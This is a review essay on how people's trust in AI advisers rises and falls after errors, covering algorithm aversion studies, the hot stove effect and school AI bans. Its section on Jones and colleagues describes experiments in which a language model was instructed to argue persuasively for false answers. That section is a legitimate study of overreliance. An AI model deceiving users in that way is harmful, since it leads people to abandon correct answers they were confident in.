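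The experiments are limited evidence of what happens after an AI failure. Participants saw 10 or 15 imperfect forecasts in a row, so the studies measure the effect of learning that a model is mediocre in absolute terms, not of seeing one shocking failure in an otherwise excellent record. Participants also had to accept or reject the model outright and could not adjust its forecasts. In Study 3b, 46% of the control group rejected the model before seeing it make any mistakes, so some of what looks like a reaction to error must have another cause, such as faith in one's own judgement.

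### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested how people respond to advice when they have not seen the adviser make mistakes. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The researchers told half the participants that it came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, since the researchers had averaged 415 people's guesses to get the figure.

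They measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The average weight was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would move to 152 if the advice came from an algorithm, but only to 149 if it came from other people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when participants forecast the popularity of songs and predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Researchers in the field, when asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected the opposite.

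The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Nobody in the weight experiment saw the algorithm err before using its advice, and in the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model err also tended to choose it. Logg and colleagues point out that other writers often cite Dietvorst and colleagues for showing a general dislike of algorithms, when their claim was about the effect of seeing one make mistakes.

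The experiments also differed in the alternative to the algorithm. Most of the 2015 participants chose between a model and themselves, whereas Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm's advice with other people's. People discount almost everyone's advice. They typically move only 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although moving halfway would usually make them more accurate. A participant who chooses her own judgement over a model's may therefore distrust algorithms, or she may think too highly of herself. In a later experiment with 403 people, the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of someone else's.

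Self-regard doesn't explain everything, though. In Study 4 of the 2015 paper, participants chose between the model and a stranger, and watching the model forecast still made them more likely to choose the stranger, whose forecasts were worse. They did choose the model more often than participants in Study 1. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly reluctant to let a machine replace them, but they are cautious about comparing separate experiments.

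People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45, when a single stranger's guess would deserve 0.5 and this advice, the average of 415 guesses, deserved much more. In another of the experiments, national security experts who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and their accuracy suffered.

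People do not always stop preferring algorithms when they first see them err. Logg and colleagues cite work from the 1990s by the Dutch researcher Jaap Dijkstra and others, in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought a computerised "expert system" had made it. In Dijkstra's 1999 study, that preference persisted after participants had seen the system make mistakes.

### Blatant mistakes

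Whether people drop an algorithm may depend on the kind of mistake they see. Almost anyone would recognise the error if a model ranked California 12th among US states for airline passengers, but few would notice if it ranked Nebraska 11 places too high, which is an equally large error.

Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman (2026), in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, define a blatant mistake as one that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Across four experiments, participants became less likely to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes. Two of the experiments compared blatant mistakes with others that were equally wrong but harder to spot. The blatant mistakes reduced reliance more, both with a predictive model in an estimation task and with a large language model in a reasoning task.

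In the same two experiments, participants avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that made the same one. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that people hold algorithms to a special standard. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so the two reactions may not be equally strong. Still, the result differs from the 2015 finding that seeing a human err did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

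The human errors in the 2015 studies may have seemed less blatant to the people judging them. Most participants were judging their own estimates, and someone who has just ranked a state 20th because it seemed reasonable is unlikely to find the mistake absurd. Study 4, in which participants watched a stranger, fits this explanation better than the other studies do. It was the only study in which seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. But confidence in the model fell by about 0.4 points, even though the model's errors were smaller.

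Another of the new experiments directly replicated what Müller-Trede and colleagues call an influential study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggested that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there too. But participants in the 2015 studies rated the model as better than the human at avoiding obvious mistakes. If blatant errors were the main reason they stopped using the model, one would expect them to rate it as worse, unless people excuse obvious mistakes in humans that they will not excuse in models.

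A blatant mistake is weaker evidence of general incompetence in an AI system than in a person, but a user who cannot check the system's answers to harder questions has little else to judge it by. In one experiment, Müller-Trede and colleagues found that increasing participants' expertise made them less likely to avoid an algorithm after blatant mistakes, perhaps because they could then judge the rest of its work.

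People choosing between two systems, or between a system and a person, will therefore tend to drop the one whose errors they can see, as the imaginary clinic did after the plum-sized miss. A language model that makes subtle errors in every report may stay in use because nobody notices them. So greater sensitivity to blatant mistakes produces both overcorrection and undercorrection.

### What is specific to algorithms

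Even if people avoid humans and algorithms alike after a blatant mistake, the avoidance may spread further when the mistake is an AI's, since Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise more broadly from AI failures. A patient might change doctors after a bad diagnosis but give up on diagnostic software altogether. The immediate reaction to the adviser that erred could then be the same in both cases, while overall use fell much more for AI.

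People may also blame algorithms more than humans for the same error, although this seems to depend on what they regard as normal. The psychologists Tariq and Koehler ran two studies in which 1,199 participants judged errors in decisions made by either a person or an algorithm. Participants judged the algorithm more harshly than the person if they had read that humans conventionally made such decisions. The difference shrank significantly if they had read that algorithms conventionally made them. Some of the apparent hostility to algorithms may therefore be a reaction to departures from usual practice, in which case it should fade in areas where AI becomes routine. However, these studies measured judgements of an error, and people can condemn a system and still use it.

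Antoniou offers a way to separate two reasons for avoiding an algorithm. People may believe that algorithms are less able than humans, or they may dislike using an algorithm even when they think it equally able. In her model, an evaluator sees a piece of work and knows whether it came from a human or an algorithm. She approves it if

expected quality ≥ c

where c is her distaste for work from that source. A low opinion of algorithms reduces the left-hand side, and a dislike of them raises the right-hand side. To tell these apart, the researcher can give evaluators clearer evidence about the quality of the work. Clearer evidence leaves less room for prior beliefs, so an aversion that disappears must have come from beliefs, while one that survives suggests a dislike.

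In a preregistered online experiment, Antoniou asked participants to judge whether answers to five economics questions were correct, and told them that either human economists or AI chatbots had written the answers. Some questions had objective answers and others were matters of judgement. Participants did not favour the human answers. Biases for and against AI could have cancelled each other out, but Antoniou found no sign of this.

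The participants in this experiment had not seen the chatbots fail, so the result does not contradict the 2015 findings. But it is evidence against the idea that people are already prejudiced against algorithms and that any error would merely confirm that prejudice. Antoniou also cites an experiment by Germann and Merkle in which investors cared about their returns and had no strong preference about whether a human or an algorithm managed their money.

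Her distinction also helps interpret the 2015 data. Participants who had watched both forecasters still expected smaller errors from the model, on average, but mostly bet on the human. Their beliefs about accuracy do not easily explain that choice on their own. A dislike of relying on a model they had seen fail would explain it, and so would an attachment to their own judgement, at least in the studies where the human forecaster was the participant.

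In some settings, people have a reason unrelated to accuracy for preferring an algorithm. Betrayal aversion is a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, beyond the dislike of losing money. In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025) set up an experimental financial market in which a human adviser and an algorithmic one posed the same risk of betrayal. Fear of betrayal made participants significantly less willing to hand decisions to the human, and those in the human condition earned 20% less as a result. The researchers found no such fear of the algorithm.

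An algorithm may thus start with an advantage when people worry that an adviser will cheat them, but that advantage may depend on people seeing it as a tool. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) cites research by Vanneste and Puranam, which found that people feel more betrayal aversion towards AI when they perceive it as an agent acting on its own account. When an assistant that books travel and moves money fails, it may then anger people in the way a dishonest broker does now.

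### How large the aversion is

Single experiments can support almost any view of how people feel about AI. Li and colleagues combined 287 results from 136 studies, with more than 119,000 participants, that compared acceptance of AI with acceptance of a human doing the same task. On average, people preferred the human by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.22).

This is a small effect. If the responses follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to AI about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. But the individual results ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, and over 90% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The average is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to any particular use of AI.

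Some predictors of acceptance help reconcile the earlier experiments. After adjusting for other differences, Li and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept AI that carried out a task than AI that gave advice, by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants in the 2015 studies had to let the model's forecasts replace their own, while those who guessed a person's weight could use as much of the advice as they liked. Acceptance was also lower for moral decisions and for tasks involving sensitive personal information.

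Acceptance was almost half a standard deviation higher when participants thought the AI was more capable than humans at the task. Describing the AI as reliable made no detectable difference. People may respond more to hearing that a system outperforms the alternative than to hearing that it rarely fails, although the analysis did not compare these two messages directly.

Little of this literature concerns disuse in the strict sense, since only 21 of the 287 results came from studies in which participants regarded the AI as more capable. In most of the others, nobody had told participants that the AI was better, so preferring a human was not necessarily a mistake. The average also does not measure what happens after an error. People could be nearly neutral towards AI in general and still abandon it quickly when it fails.

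The reluctance appears to be declining. Acceptance rose by 0.02 standard deviations with each later year of publication, a rate that would close a gap of 0.15 in seven or eight years. The standard error is nearly half the size of that estimate, so the true rate could be much slower or nearly twice as fast. A more favorable general attitude does not necessarily make people more tolerant of failure. The 2015 participants who had not seen the model perform had very high expectations of it, which left more room for disappointment when it erred.

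### Language models as judges of algorithms

AI systems now also have to decide whether to rely on people or on other algorithms, and their training texts contain plenty of human suspicion of machines. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight language models in mid-2024. Asked to rate their trust from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, every model rated human experts higher on average than algorithms, by between 5 and 31 points.

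The researchers then adapted the betting experiment. Each language model saw ten predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and had to bet on one of the two forecasters for the next case. One forecaster was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better one in half of the trials. The language models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when predicting students' performance, and favoured it in all six tasks. Many models bet on the worse forecaster more often when the human was the better one. The bias disappeared when the researchers relabelled both forecasters as algorithms.

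These models rated humans as more trustworthy but bet on algorithms, the reverse of the human participants who expected the model to do better but bet on themselves. When Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the stated preference for humans had almost disappeared and the bets followed the forecasters' records much more closely. The researchers warn that this improvement could make newer models less suitable as stand-ins for people in experiments, since people have such biases.

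## How reliance on AI changes after repeated success and failure

In most experiments on algorithm aversion, participants watch some forecasts and then choose once whether to bet on the model or on themselves. But people who use AI in daily life may consult the same system for months and see it succeed and fail many times. If they swing between accepting everything and refusing everything, studies that follow people through a series of answers should show it.

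Those studies mostly show that people rely heavily on conversational AI from the first question and cut back, though usually not completely, when they learn that it was wrong. In many settings, they never find out.

### The expectation of perfection

Researchers who study how people work with machines had an explanation for such swings well before chatbots. They argued that people expect a machine to be almost perfect but expect a colleague to make mistakes, so a machine's first error comes as a shock and trust in it falls further than trust in a colleague would. Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann compared the two kinds of trust in a 2007 review, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*. Psychologists call the underlying belief the perfect automation schema. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson,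 Capiola and colleagues, 2023) describes it as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness after a failure.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, reported three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students with little experience of an automated aid assumed it was reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. But the explanation also made students rely more on an aid even when it was not reliable enough to justify it.

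Someone might expect a great deal from a machine and still forgive its errors. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* therefore introduced a questionnaire that scores people separately on high expectations and on all-or-none thinking, which is roughly the belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. Until then, researchers had assumed that people with the perfect automation schema lose more trust after an error, but had no way of measuring who held it. The evidence since has been mixed, and Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that newer research contradicts the older findings.

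Trust may also affect behaviour more when the partner is a machine. *The dynamics of trust* describes two simulated process-control experiments in which operators gave more work to partners they trusted, whether human or automated, but the link was weaker when the partner was human. So after the same loss of trust, operators might take more work away from a machine than from a person.

### Advisers that are always wrong

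The best recent evidence on language models supports the part of the schema about high expectations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered those five again.

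In most conditions, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. Over the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the final question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Its final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong about it.

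| Final question | Adviser's record so far | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiments 1 and 2) | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Participant unsure (Experiments 1 and 2) | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Participant unsure (Experiments 1 and 2) | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Always right | 67% | 38% |
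| Participant sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. An adviser that had been wrong in every conversation still persuaded almost half of the participants to give up a correct answer, although they had been 95% confident in it on average.

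These experiments provide the main evidence that overreliance can be the more common fault. In Experiment 2, the adviser was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right, so on questions they were unsure about, participants accepted roughly nine in ten wrong answers and rejected only about one in ten right ones. In Experiment 1, 61% of unsure participants switched to the adviser's answer even after feedback showed that it had been wrong four times in a row.

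The 67% is harder to judge. These participants abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, which is overreliance under every definition. But they had just seen the adviser get four questions right and learned that two of their own confident answers were wrong, so deferring to the adviser was reasonable. Matching reliance to a system's record gives little protection when a system with a good record fails.

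Participants noticed some of the falsehoods. During the first four conversations in Experiment 3, people without feedback accepted the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet resisting several false arguments did not make them warier of the adviser later. In Experiment 2, participants rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but then followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

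Reliance began high, although the researchers had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the adviser proved itself. Experiment 4 compared GPT-5, a newer model, with human advisers, who were other participants. The first time the adviser disagreed with them, 83% of people switched to the language model's answer and 50% to the human's. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "is lost rather than gained", which is a little too strong because most of the answers behind the 83% were true. A comparison limited to advisers that were equally likely to be right or wrong suggests that four correct answers raised the switching rate from 74% to 90%, although the increase was less certain in a larger set of first conversations.

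The same experiment offers a test of whether people forgive machines less than humans. By the final question, 90% of participants followed a language model that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Errors reduced reliance on the language model much more than reliance on the human, as the schema predicts. But even after two errors in four conversations, participants followed the model about as often as they followed humans with a perfect record. These humans were amateurs who wrote about a quarter as much text per message as the model, so participants might have followed an expert more often.

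Several features of the experiments probably raised overreliance. Participants earned nothing for being right, and the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible, even when it had to lie. Commercial chatbots are usually designed to answer correctly, so a user who defers to one on a physics puzzle will be wrong less often than these participants were. However, feedback is often missing outside the laboratory too. People mostly ask about things they do not know, and the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many things besides the advice.

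### Late errors and slow recovery

Even when people see an AI make an error, the effect on their trust may depend on when it comes. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine themselves as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. In most groups it made one mistake, flagging a harmless image as dangerous, either first, last or at a random point. The researchers had asked other people beforehand which mistakes seemed severe.

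A severe error at the end lowered trust the most. People who saw one rated their trust at 2.72 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.35 for those whose final error was minor. In the military setting, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error. In the social media setting, the gap was 0.55 points and not statistically significant.

Freel and colleagues infer that people are more forgiving when less is at stake, but the data support this only weakly. Each combination of setting, severity and timing had about 23 people, and the settings did not differ significantly in the overall analysis. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors, the distinct effect of errors that were both severe and late was no longer significant (p = 0.08), although severity and timing each still mattered.

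Late errors may look worse simply because no correct classifications follow them. People who saw the error first then saw 13 correct classifications before rating their trust, while those who saw it last rated their trust immediately. One participant who saw an early mistake wrote that the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". The results are therefore as much evidence about recovery as about timing. The study also measured only trust, so it doesn't show whether people who gave lower ratings would have used the classifier less.

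An older experiment, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), found much less recovery. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence figure. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the truth. The questions were fictional, so nobody could know the answers. Normally the system was right about 70% of the time and its confidence was a useful guide, but for some participants answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and came with confidence of 70% or more.

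Participants who saw five bad answers bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that did not see them. After those answers, they earned 4.0 cents per question, while the control group earned 5.2 cents. By the last 20 questions, they could judge the system almost as well as the control group, with 90% of judgements correct compared with 92%, but their bets had not recovered.

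Participants in this experiment could bet either that the AI's answer was right or that it was wrong. Smaller bets therefore show that they had lost confidence in their ability to tell when the system was right, which is different from refusing to use it. This loss of confidence cost them money. A person's bets fell significantly after three or more confidently wrong answers, but not after one.

Trust returns more readily in some other studies, though often slowly. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people viewed a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which was wrong. Trust fell at once and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, so each equal gain in trust took more correct answers than the one before. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, found that malfunctions in automated driving lowered trust only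 temporarily, with trust recovering during error-free driving.

These studies differ too much to give a single recovery time. After five confident errors in a row, people may conclude that the confidence figure is worthless, and 45 good answers may not be enough to change their minds. They have much less to unlearn after one wrong trivia answer.

Research on people at work is scarcer. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) examined how the timing of errors affects people's willingness to follow AI advice, which is closer to reliance than a trust rating is. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) summarises related work by the same group. In repeated legal decisions, people's trust varied with the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation it gave and the timing of its errors. In a field study, logistics professionals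 came to trust an AI planning system even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust also depended on the system's transparency and consistency and on their own values. This fits Lee and See's suggestion that trust is more stable when it rests on more than a record of performance.

### One person or different people

Averages don't show whether an individual's reliance on AI swings sharply. In Experiment 1 of Jones and colleagues, the adviser that was right half the time persuaded 77% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. Everyone might have become somewhat more doubtful, or about three in ten of those who would once have followed it might have stopped listening altogether while the rest carried on as before. Each person disagreed with the adviser only twice in those four conversations, too few times to distinguish these possibilities.

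The betting experiment comes closer, because Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared each person's bets before and after the bad answers. The same people did bet less afterwards, but only by an average of 1.4 cents out of a possible 10.

People also differ in how they respond to similar failures. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations (plausible but false statements by language models). Of the 187 who used such models, 31% described a significant loss of trust, 20% a minor loss and 49% none.

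The 49% figure may overstate people's tolerance. About a third of the users said they had never experienced a hallucination or weren't sure whether they had, and people who haven't noticed an error have no reason to lose trust. People who had given up on AI were also less likely to answer a survey about using it. But some of the reported losses of trust may have been brief reactions to the questionnaire, which included an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust," and wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT altogether.

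About 11% of participants described adjusting their trust in AI to the task, so they could look like enthusiasts or sceptics to someone who saw them do only one kind of task. One participant trusted the information completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Another relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex questions outside their own knowledge.

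Personality seems to matter less than experience, at least over a few conversations. Across their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoying effortful thinking were about four percentage points less likely to be persuaded. Self-rated expertise in the subject made no difference. In Experiment 3, learning that the adviser had always been wrong, rather than always right, reduced the share of people who followed it by 46 percentage points.

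The evidence suggests that a person's reliance on AI changes with the errors they learn about, and that the size of this change varies between people. None of these studies shows the same users going from routine overreliance to complete avoidance. The experiments could hardly have shown this, because participants could ignore the adviser or place a low bet but could not stop its next answer from appearing on the screen.

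### The hot stove effect

Outside the laboratory, a disappointed user can stop using the AI, and then she never sees the correct answers that might have restored her trust. This is Denrell and March's hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even when it is cold.

Suppose a person's usual method is right 80% of the time and she tries an AI tool. She checks its first five outputs and quits if two or more are wrong. If the tool's accuracy is *a* and its errors are independent, the chance that she keeps it is

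a⁵ + 5a⁴(1 − a)

The first term is the chance of no errors, and the second is the chance of exactly one. For a tool that is 90% accurate, the total is 92%, so 8% of users drop a tool that is better than their usual method. For a tool that is 70% accurate, the total is 53%, so just over half of users keep a tool that is worse than their usual method.

At this point, the rule produces far more overreliance than disuse. But the users who kept the poor tool go on seeing its outputs, and those who dropped the good one do not. If users who stay apply the same rule to every new batch of five, the balance reverses:

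| Outputs checked | Have dropped the 90% tool | Still use the 70% tool |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 28% |
| 15 | 23% | 15% |
| 50 | 57% | Under 1% |

After 50 outputs, almost everyone has abandoned the poor tool, but more than half have also abandoned the good one. The bias arises because quitting is permanent and each decision rests on only five outputs, not because anyone in the example dislikes algorithms.

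A more patient user could wait for all 50 outputs and quit only if more than ten were wrong. She would then drop the good tool about 1% of the time and keep the poor one about 8% of the time. But with the poor tool, she would receive about 15 wrong outputs before deciding, compared with ten from her usual method. The extra errors may be acceptable for restaurant recommendations but not for drug doses.

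The table also assumes that she notices every error, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that she often would not. If she notices only half of them, a 90% tool looks 95% accurate and a 70% tool looks 85% accurate. After the first five outputs, 2% of users would drop the 90% tool and 84% would keep the 70% tool. If she notices no errors, she keeps both tools indefinitely.

Differences in how visible errors are help explain why experiments can find both aversion and overreliance. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people every error as it happened, which makes them likely to stop using the tool. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may not notice any errors. Feedback lets people discover that they are relying on a bad tool, but it also exposes the ordinary errors that drive some of them away from a good one.

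The example is a model and does not measure how often people abandon AI. Real users may hear from colleagues that a tool is better than they thought, or try it again when a new version appears. Those who do not try again may be judging a product that no longer exists. Jones and colleagues had to switch to GPT-5 between their third and fourth experiments because OpenAI had withdrawn the model they were using. Someone who gave up on the old model after a bad week would have no experience of its replacement.

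Some people distrust AI before they have used it. Five people in the survey by Ryser and colleagues had never used a language model, and one of them explained, "I don't trust the quality". That person may be right about the tasks they have in mind, but cannot find out without trying a model or watching someone else use one.

### How distrust spreads

A user who stops using one AI tool may still try another, depending on how much her distrust of the first extends to other AI tools.

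Loss of trust can spread from one subject to another within a single system. In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and mathematics questions and made the system confidently wrong on only one of the two subjects. Participants' bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the effect carried over to questions on which the system had performed normally. Participants distinguished between the subjects, but less than the system's record justified.

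Distrust after a failure can also spread from one AI system to another. In studies of AI in government, including systems that allocate benefits or assist the police, Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise more from an AI's failure than from a human's. For instance, people who learn that one state's system miscalculated disability payments might expect another state's system to do the same, but they would probably treat a careless official as an individual case.

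Longoni and colleagues argue that people generalise more from an AI system's failure than from a person's because they see AI systems as more alike than humans are, not because they dislike AI in general. One system's failure therefore affects how people judge others, even when the systems share little beyond the label "AI".

Success may not build trust as easily as failure reduces it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant helped to catch the mistake. Participants trusted the adviser less after the error, even though every final schedule was correct, but they did not trust the AI more for helping to correct it. Each person saw only one such interaction, so repeated corrections might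 increase trust in the AI. If they do not, a system that prevents errors will do little to restore trust in AI after a failure elsewhere.

When distrust spreads from one AI tool to others, it can turn a sensible decision into an overcorrection. Suppose the first tool a person tries is the 70% one. There is a 47% chance that she drops it after five outputs, and she is right to do so, because her usual method is better. But if she concludes that all AI tools are like this one, she will never try the 90% tool. If everyone started with the 70% tool and generalized this way, 47% of people would never try the 90% tool, whereas only 8% would have dropped it after seeing its own first five outputs.

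## Bans and reversals by schools, governments and companies

A person who gives up on an AI tool usually affects only her own work, but when a school board, ministry or employer gives up on one, thousands of people lose it at once, including those it served well. Many participants in the experiments kept using advice they doubted but gave it less weight. Institutions find this hard to do because they need a rule that staff can follow and somebody can enforce, and a ban is the simplest such rule.

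Research lacks direct comparisons of how far institutions and individuals cut back after the same failure. There are reasons to expect institutions to cut back more, but most of the evidence for those reasons comes from outside AI.

### Why an institution might react more strongly

In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, but he had lost count of the hearings that criticised it for approving one. Patients can complain about an approved drug that harms them, but they may never hear of an unapproved one that would have saved their lives. Similarly, the radiologists in the imaginary clinic drew few complaints for the tumours they missed.

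The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit. Healy and Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although by the paper's estimate a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

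Fear of blame can also keep a failing system in use, because the official who bought it may prefer to stay quiet rather than withdraw it and admit a mistake. If institutions act to avoid blame, they are likely to respond too slowly while a failure is private and too drastically once it is public.

Liability can have a similar effect. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A hospital faces a less obvious risk when its AI is right. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and about 73% did so when an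 AI had flagged the bleed. Hospitals therefore have an incentive to switch off tools that can produce evidence against their doctors, even if the doctors then miss more. That incentive would weaken if courts came to regard AI as part of ordinary care. The study tested jurors rather than hospitals, so it shows that the incentive exists but not that anyone has acted on it.

The case for press attention is weaker. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed about 105,000 versions of headlines that Upworthy had tested on its readers. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by about 2.3%. This gives editors a reason to report the overdose rather than those a system prevented, but it is little evidence of how officials respond to the coverage.

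Announcing a ban is much quicker than carrying out a review. In September 2026, administrators in Los Angeles used web-filtering software to keep some 378,000 pupils from using generative AI on school devices (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The committee working out a lasting policy has meetings scheduled until April 2027. A review has to begin by finding out which AI products are in use, which can be difficult. At the press conference where New York City announced its own restrictions, a reporter pointed out that the city had had no list of the AI products in its schools earlier that summer (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2026).

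### New York City's schools

New York City, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after the chatbot's release. A spokesperson cited harm to learning and doubts about whether its answers were safe and accurate. Schools could still request access to teach pupils about the technology. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the block. He wrote in Chalkbeat, an education news site, that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for pupils and teachers.

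The city imposed the block as a precaution against a new product that often produced confident-sounding falsehoods, not in response to a particular failure in its schools. The block had no end date, and the city had not tied it to any study that would show when to lift it. Pupils could still use ChatGPT at home, so the block mattered most to those who had no device of their own. It was a defensible response to uncertainty for a few weeks and harder to defend after that, but nobody had measured the harm or the benefit.

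The city then set up an AI policy office, and in March 2026 it issued guidance that sorted uses of AI into traffic-light categories. The guidance told teachers not to use AI to determine grades, so Hidalgo (2026) overstates the case in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* by writing that it restricted nothing. But according to Gioino (2026), in *Mamdani to New York City kids*, it left pupils' own use in a vague middle category, to be approached with caution.

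In April a coalition of more than 250 doctors, child development experts and advocacy organisations called for a five-year moratorium on AI in schools. In June, 29 of the 51 members of the City Council signed a letter asking for an immediate pause. Parents and teachers rallied at City Hall over the summer, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the March guidance had "missed the mark". Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* reports that the city also stopped buying software for a time.

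On 2 September 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from New York City's programme for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) gives the number affected as nearly 600,000, two-thirds of all pupils. The city exempted assistive technology for pupils with disabilities and some tools for pupils learning English, and it let teachers keep using AI to plan lessons. It also discontinued more than 38 programs or disabled their AI features, including those of Amira, a reading tutor.

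Up to 50,000 high school pupils can take part in five pilots under a trained teacher's supervision, with at most five classes per school. The programs include Quill, which helps pupils read closely and support claims with evidence, and Edia, which coaches them through mathematics step by step. Companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, are banned in every grade. A coalition of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and experts will assess the moratorium and the pilots, then publish a report with recommendations for later years.

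Mamdani and Samuels defended this by arguing that children learn by struggling with hard problems and by working with teachers and one another. Mamdani also objected to companies mining children's data, and said he had yet to see a study without industry sponsorship that showed benefits for younger pupils. Neither cited an AI failure in the city's classrooms as a reason. One supporter, Assemblymember Jo Anne Simon, mentioned misbehaviour by AI models, but she was referring to a report on OpenAI's models by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, not to anything in a school.

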